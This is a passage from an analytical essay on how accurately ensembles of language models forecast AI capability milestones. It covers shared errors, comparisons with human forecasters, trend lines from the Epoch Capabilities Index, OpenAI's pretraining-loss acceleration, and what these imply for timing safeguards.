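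These forecasts don't show a general bias towards slow progress. All six models forecast that the record would rise by between 3 and 10 points by October, and Anthropic's November score was nearly 10 points above the April record. The forecasts also contain some noise of the kind that averaging reduces. For example, GPT-OSS forecast a lower record for April 2027 than for October 2026, which is impossible because a record can't fall.

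The scores depend on who does the testing. Anthropic reported a score of 57.8% for Claude Fable 5 without tools, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives an independent result of 53%, which is lower because the model refused 9% of the questions. This 4.8-point gap is almost as large as the 5.2-point rise that a typical model predicted for the version without tools, from 56.8% in April to 62% in October.

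One question did fit the pattern of forecasts that were too late. The researchers told the six models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May 2026, earlier than any of them had predicted. But the R&D World table lists a score of 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed in April. Either the starting figure was out of date or someone later retested the model under different conditions. Either way, some of the rise to 83% was not progress that a forecaster could have foreseen.

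Six models answering questions about one benchmark provide far fewer than six independent tests, and two of the six were trained only on data from 2023 or earlier. CUSP's forecasts for 2027 will provide a better test, except those for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The record there was already 94.6%, so no forecast above it could miss by much.

### Comparisons with people

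Bots that match professional forecasters on general questions may not match them on questions about AI. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) argues that how well models forecast depends on what they are asked. No published study appears to have tested this by giving people and models the same questions about AI milestones before anyone knew the answers, then scoring their forecasts.

The FutureEval tournaments come closest. Metaculus lists AI among the topics in its spring 2026 round, and one question was whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 1 May, which it was. But Metaculus broke down the results for bots and professionals by type of question, not by topic. The two groups had only 99 questions in common, spread over 17 topics, so there were probably too few about AI to settle anything. Many of the AI questions also concerned companies and governments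 more than what AI can do.

Wu and colleagues ran a small comparison of people and GPT-4o on 100 AI advances from CUSP. For each advance, both read the same evidence, all of it from before the event.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the advance would happen | 73% | 52.5% |
| Which approach would work | 67% | 40% |
| Date score (1 is perfect) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The people did much better, but they had an unfair advantage because they answered after many of the advances had happened. GPT-4o's training data didn't cover that period. The researchers told the participants to skip anything they recognised, but someone who has followed AI since 2024 knows roughly what became possible and when, even without remembering a particular paper.

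GPT-4o was also one of the weakest models in the study. In the main test, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach for 82% of AI advances without reading any evidence. The people scored 67% on a different set of questions, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 would have beaten them, but GPT-4o's result is a poor guide to current models.

Park and colleagues got the opposite result in an even smaller test. Seven doctoral students in machine learning and language processing each predicted 20 benchmark scores from descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average, and GPT-5 did better than the students. They were predicting how existing systems had scored, the kind of task language models do best.

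Neither test compared a crowd with an ensemble. Park and colleagues scored the students' 140 predictions individually, and averaging seven people's answers to the same description would probably have reduced the error.

### Why models might be late together

If models share a bias towards predicting slow progress, its cause matters because some causes are easy to remove, while others affect every model an organiser could add to an ensemble. Researchers have tested parts of some explanations but have not tested any explanation directly.

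The wording of the questions may explain some of CUSP's late dates. One question asks by which date "in the future" an AI system will reach 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the answer was June 2025. A model that assumes it is already later than that can't answer correctly. This problem would most affect events before a model's cutoff, which the average lateness figures exclude. But a model that doesn't know today's date still has to guess it, and if the guess is too late, all its forecast dates will be late.

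Models can also give different forecasts when asked for a date rather than a probability. DeepSeek R1 said, with 70% confidence, that a model of limited size would reach certain scores on three benchmarks by August 2025, and this happened. When asked for the date of the same event, it said July 2026, which is inconsistent with its first answer. This is a single example, which Wu and colleagues chose for another purpose, but it suggests that some of the lateness in models' forecasts comes from how they answer date questions and may not affect their probabilities.

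Outdated training text is a more general explanation. A model whose data end in 2024 was trained mostly on text about systems from 2023 and earlier, and it may base its estimate of a task's difficulty on what those systems could do. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o has the oldest data in CUSP and its forecast dates were too late by the largest margin, but Llama's data are almost as old and its dates were the least late. Wu and colleagues also let models search for extra material from before the cutoff. For events after the cutoff, this raised GPT-5.4's date score only from 0.24 to 0.31 and Claude's from 0.27 to 0.28, but it didn't test whether more recent news would help. The experiment by Shan and colleagues shows that models have less information about newer systems, but not that models underestimate those systems.

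Models may also have learned caution from people. Their training data include expert surveys, forecasts and commentary that predicted slow progress on many AI benchmarks. If this is the cause, models from rival companies would share the bias because they were all trained on the same literature, and adding more models to an ensemble would not reduce it. This is conjecture, since none of these studies compared models trained with and without that literature.

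The mistakes in CUSP don't all fit this explanation. One question was whether any system would reach 90% on Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark, by June 2025. Even with web search, GPT-5.4 answered Yes, because scores had already reached about 85% and were rising quickly. No system reached 90% by then. A model that had simply absorbed human caution would have been more likely to answer No.

Instructions are the easiest of the possible causes to test and remove. Metaculus prompts all its own bots to lean towards the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". In spring 2026, 65 bots running different models used this prompt. If this advice lowers one model's forecast of change, it probably lowers the others' too, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the resulting error, even if the models had nothing else in common.

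For example, suppose the sentence halves the odds that each model gives to an event. If every model started at 60%, each forecast would fall to 43%, and so would the ensemble's median. The lower forecast would be more accurate on most Metaculus questions, because about 70% of those on the main site resolve No. For a milestone that AI is about to reach, the sentence would move every model's forecast in the wrong direction.

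We don't know how strongly the sentence affects forecasts. Metaculus says that changes to prompts matter less for stronger models, so the sentence may have little effect on the newest ones. It can't explain the late dates in CUSP, because CUSP's published date questions contain no such advice. A direct test would be to run the same models with and without the sentence on a set of AI questions, some of which resolve No.

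The prompt's instruction to each model to describe the outcome "if nothing changed" is also ambiguous when applied to AI. For a benchmark whose record has been rising by three points a month, it could mean that the record stays where it is or that it keeps rising at the same rate. Over six months, the two readings differ by 18 points.

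## How to read an ensemble's forecast of an AI milestone

Suppose twelve language models each estimate the chance that an AI milestone will arrive within a year, and their log-odds average −1.39, a probability of 20%. The sizes of the ensemble's errors are also hypothetical, but working through the example shows how far a reader should trust the 20%.

If each model has a separate error of about 0.5 in log-odds, roughly two thirds of the forecasts will fall between 13% and 29%. Averaging twelve models shrinks the separate error to $0.5/\sqrt{12} = 0.14$, so the one-standard-error range is −1.53 to −1.24 in log-odds, or about 18% to 22%.

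Now suppose the models also share an error of about 1.0, in a direction nobody knows. The two kinds of error combine to

$$\sqrt{1.0^2 + \frac{0.5^2}{12}} = 1.01,$$

and the range becomes about 8% to 41%. With a thousand models it would be 8% to 40%.

The twelve answers look the same in both cases, because a shared error leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Even close agreement would therefore not narrow the wider range. The models' errors in this example have a correlation of 0.8, so the twelve give about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

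Extremizing by a factor of 2 would double the log-odds to −2.77 and lower the forecast to 5.9%. That makes sense only if the models' forecasts were based on separate pieces of evidence. A large shared error is a reason to raise the forecast instead. If the error is equally likely to make the forecast too high or too low, averaging the probability over the error's possible sizes gives about 24%, because a 20% forecast has more room to rise than to fall. The same twelve answers can therefore support 5.9% or 24%, and the reader can't tell from the answers alone which is better.

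### Estimating the shared error from past questions

An organiser can look for the shared error in the ensemble's record on AI questions that have already resolved. Suppose the ensemble forecast about 20% on twenty of them, and seven resolved Yes instead of the expected four. In log-odds, 20% is −1.39 and seven in twenty is −0.62, so the ensemble was too low by 0.77. Adding 0.77 to a new forecast of 20% would raise it to 35%.

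Twenty questions are too few to justify much confidence in this correction. The 95% interval for the true rate of Yes answers runs from about 18% to 57%, so the original 20% could have been right. Estimating the correction to within ±0.25 would take nearly 400 independent questions, and AI questions aren't independent. If their outcomes have a correlation of even 0.2, the twenty questions give about as much information as four independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 7% to 80%.

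Past forecasts usually vary, so in practice the organiser would fit a line,

$$\text{log-odds of Yes} = a + b \times \text{the ensemble's log-odds}.$$

Here $a$ measures a constant bias, and $b$ shows whether to make the forecasts more extreme (above 1) or more moderate (below 1). The line corrects only errors that repeat. To measure a shared error that changes from year to year, the organiser has to compare errors across years, and few years are available. With five years of results, an estimated shared error of 1.0 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9, however many questions each year contained.

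Questions about scores are more informative than yes-or-no questions because they show the size of a miss as well as its direction. But a single year of them still gives little evidence of whether a crowd tends to predict too much or too little progress. On the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the human crowd's median forecasts implied about 13% too little progress on average. If the benchmarks are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from 40% too little to 26% too much. LLM ensembles appear to have no comparable published record on AI.

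The nearest substitute comes from Spiro, who sorted some of his Metaculus questions by topic. On 24 technology questions, the three models' average probability was 25 percentage points higher than the share of events that happened, the largest gap in his five categories. Applying this figure would lower the ensemble's 20%, but the late dates that models gave for scientific advances suggest raising it. The figure has a standard error of roughly nine points, few of the questions may have concerned AI capabilities, and the models had no access to news. A correction learned on one kind of question can fail on another, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this as an open problem.

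### Adding a trend line

Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, so the organiser might add a member that errs for other reasons. Suppose the new member has an error of 1.2, compared with the ensemble's 1.01. If the two errors are uncorrelated, giving the new member half the weight cuts the combined error to 0.78. If their correlation is 0.6, the combined error falls only to 0.99.

A trend line is the easiest candidate to produce. Xu and colleagues find no established evidence that language models extend a series of numbers better than specialised methods do. They cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

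The Epoch Capabilities Index gives such a line something to extend after individual benchmarks become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and GPT-5 stood at 2.65.

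If the twelve models' milestone were a 50% score on a benchmark of difficulty 3.3, a trend line starting from GPT-5 would reach 3.2 after a year, just short of the milestone. At twice the pace, AI would pass the milestone in about seven months. The trend line's forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the pace stays the same.

Ho and colleagues extended the trend line as it stood in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). They chose that date because it was the worst one for the trend line. The extended line would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Even a slight miss on this scale can matter, since by their conversion 0.1 units corresponds to software tasks about 45% longer.

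They also tested a way of detecting such breaks. In simulations, it usually caught a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. On the real data, it showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024. This was the largest acceleration in the record, but it would not have set off the alarm, which had a threshold of 2.

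Fitting a curve instead of a straight line doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes of trend by fitting each to early data and testing it on later data. For three of the four measures of capability, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well but imply very different futures. The fourth measure, a set of programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly covered mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and training is easier. An organiser would need a trend for the kind of task in the milestone.

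In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests looking at each company separately, but calls the data sparse and noisy. On this reading, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone, and Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. A single trend line for the whole field would blur the two together.

The newer, faster trend has also underpredicted scores at least once. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, where GPT-5 scores about 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

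### Specialists and differently trained models

Human specialists know things that a trend line leaves out, but many of them start their forecasts from that line. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one forecaster doing this for 2026. The trend implied that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of a little under 20 hours half the time, and the forecaster raised this to 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimate of about 12 hours. The forecaster doesn't take that estimate literally, because the test has few very long tasks, but still concluded that the forecast had been too low. Combining this forecast with a trend line would have counted much of the same error twice.

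Specialists can also lack information that everyone else lacks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the published part surprised Tom Davidson, who studies this question professionally. He writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the speed-up was much larger than he had realised or expected. Staff at AI companies could supply some of the missing information, though they have commercial reasons to sound optimistic and may not be free to explain their forecasts.

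Models trained differently are the remaining possible source of variety. Mantic's specially trained model added useful variety to an ensemble, but it was trained for forecasting in general, and nobody has shown that such a model makes different mistakes about AI progress. An organiser could check by comparing the models' past errors on AI questions, but few of these questions have resolved.

### A change of pace that outsiders could not see

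*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) gives figures, previously kept internal at OpenAI, on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word fragment in a huge body of text. The usual measure of how well it predicts, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is lower when the model predicts better.

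In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. METR's staff got these rates by fitting a line with one bend to the data. Anyone extending the old line would have expected one year's improvement at the new pace to take about seven years.

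For nine months after the bend, none of the ensemble's likely members could have accounted for it. Trend lines used public benchmarks, outside specialists had no access to the figures, and language models are trained on published text. If the bend had raised the true chance of the milestone from 20% to 40%, the models would still have forecast 20%, and the people asked to check their forecasts might have done the same.

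It is less clear how much the change matters for milestones. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching break. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra text when working out an answer, and that this ability can drive benchmark scores while loss barely changes.

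Capability has risen before without a matching fall in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on that stage. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

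The bend could also be a one-off. The forum user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line should flatten, and extending it would give forecasts that are too high. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into fragments. Without that correction, the change could have hidden earlier progress and made the old line look too flat. He doubts that the bend as a whole is an artefact, but notes that the sample of text was small.

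Now that the figures are public, the organiser can add them to the models' prompt. All twelve models will have the evidence, but they may all interpret it the same way. For the 20% forecast, it seems reasonable to assume a larger shared error than before, and perhaps to treat 20% as slightly low. The loss data alone don't justify a specific new probability.

### Whether people remain a separate check

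In 2024, combined forecasts from a language-model system and a human crowd were slightly more accurate than the crowd's alone. That advantage could disappear if people consult the same models before forecasting. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

His second study used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. For each one, he took the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 and its first after 1 February 2023. He compared these with the three models' forecasts, which he collected in 2025. The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' (a correlation of 0.20), but both could have been moving towards the truth. Spiro therefore fitted

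$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 D,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the crowd's forecast, $R$ is the distance from its old forecast to the outcome, and $D$ is the distance from its old forecast to the models' forecast. The last coefficient, $\beta_2$, measures any pull towards the models beyond the pull towards the truth.

The estimate was 0.023, with a p-value of 0.36. If the crowd had forecast 30% and the models 70%, the models would have raised the crowd's forecast by about one percentage point. The 95% interval for that effect ranges from one point away from the models' forecast to three points towards it.

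The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance, but his own standard error implies about 1,300. He also reports that the variance of the crowd's forecasts didn't shrink. This is weak evidence about herding, because Metaculus gives one crowd forecast per question, and the variance between questions can stay the same while individual forecasts on each question become more alike.

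The dates of Spiro's study limit it more than its size does. It compares the crowd before ChatGPT's release with the crowd about two months after, when few people could have made a habit of consulting it. The models Spiro used to measure the pull did not exist yet. An organiser therefore can't use his result to judge whether a human panel in late 2026 is independent of the models it is supposed to check.

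In his third study, Spiro tested whether people's biases had come to resemble those of the models. He calculated the average bias of people and of models in five categories of question. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. He suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training text. If he is right, people and models could share errors even if no forecaster used a chatbot.

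But there are only five categories, and some contain very few questions. The health category has only six from after ChatGPT's launch. When Spiro shuffled the data at random, the correlation often changed by as much as it had in the real data (p = 0.92). Chance in how the questions resolved may also explain part of the early match. Spiro gives one model bias per category, and about three quarters of the questions come from before the launch. If unusually many of those resolved No, the forecasts of both the models and the earlier crowd would look too high, whether or not they shared a bias.

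An organiser can preserve some independence among panellists by asking each for a first forecast before they consult any model. Panellists can then submit a final forecast and say which models they used for it. Over time, comparing the two sets of forecasts would also show how much consulting models changes people's forecasts, which Spiro's data could not show.

### Uses that tolerate a shared error

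An ensemble's ranking of milestones can be useful even when its models share a large error. Suppose the models give one milestone 20% and another 40%, and both forecasts are too low by 1.0 in log-odds. The corrected forecasts are 40% and 64%, so the second milestone is still more likely. A group deciding which of thirty milestones to study first can therefore use the ranking even if it distrusts every number. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error differs between topics, for example if the models underestimate progress in mathematics but not in robotics.

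Changes over time are informative for a similar reason. If the same ensemble goes from 20% to 35% in a month, its log-odds have risen by 0.77. The models' separate errors would typically account for a change of only about 0.2, and a constant shared error cancels out when the forecasts are subtracted. The organiser has to keep the models and the prompt the same, or a software update could be mistaken for the effect of new information. The rise is then a reason to find out what the models read, since it may reflect real evidence or one misleading article that reached all twelve.

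Misjudging the pace of progress also matters less when forecasting benchmark scores only a month or two ahead. If models forecast a rise of two points a month and the score actually rises by four, they will be two points too low after a month and 24 after a year. Short-range forecasts also resolve quickly, which gradually builds the record needed to estimate the models' shared error. A major release just before the deadline can still make any one of these forecasts wrong.

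### Low probabilities and delayed safeguards

The riskiest use of an ensemble's forecast is to delay a safeguard because the probability is low. Suppose a safeguard costs a quarter as much as the harm it would prevent if the milestone arrived, so it is worth having whenever the probability is above 25%. An ensemble forecast of 20% is below that threshold, but the right forecast may be above it. The chance of that is only 2% with separate errors alone, but 39% with the shared error of 1.0.

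A single decision of this kind depends on the average probability, which is about 24% once the shared error is included. Waiting is still the better choice, but only narrowly, and extremizing the forecast to 5.9% would hide that. If past results suggested that the ensemble's forecasts were too low by even 0.2 in log-odds, the average would rise to 27% and waiting would no longer be the better choice.

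The danger grows when several decisions depend on the same ensemble. Suppose a government postpones ten safeguards because the ensemble gives each of ten milestones a 5% chance. If the forecasts are right and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 1% chance that three or more milestones arrive in the same year, leaving the government without the safeguards for them. If all ten forecasts share an error of 1.0, that chance is about 7%.

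One alternative is to prepare the safeguard in advance and start it when a chosen measure reaches a set level, such as a benchmark score well short of the milestone. This relies less on the forecast, but outsiders must be able to see the measurement in time. OpenAI's loss curve bent in February 2026, but the public didn't see it until November.
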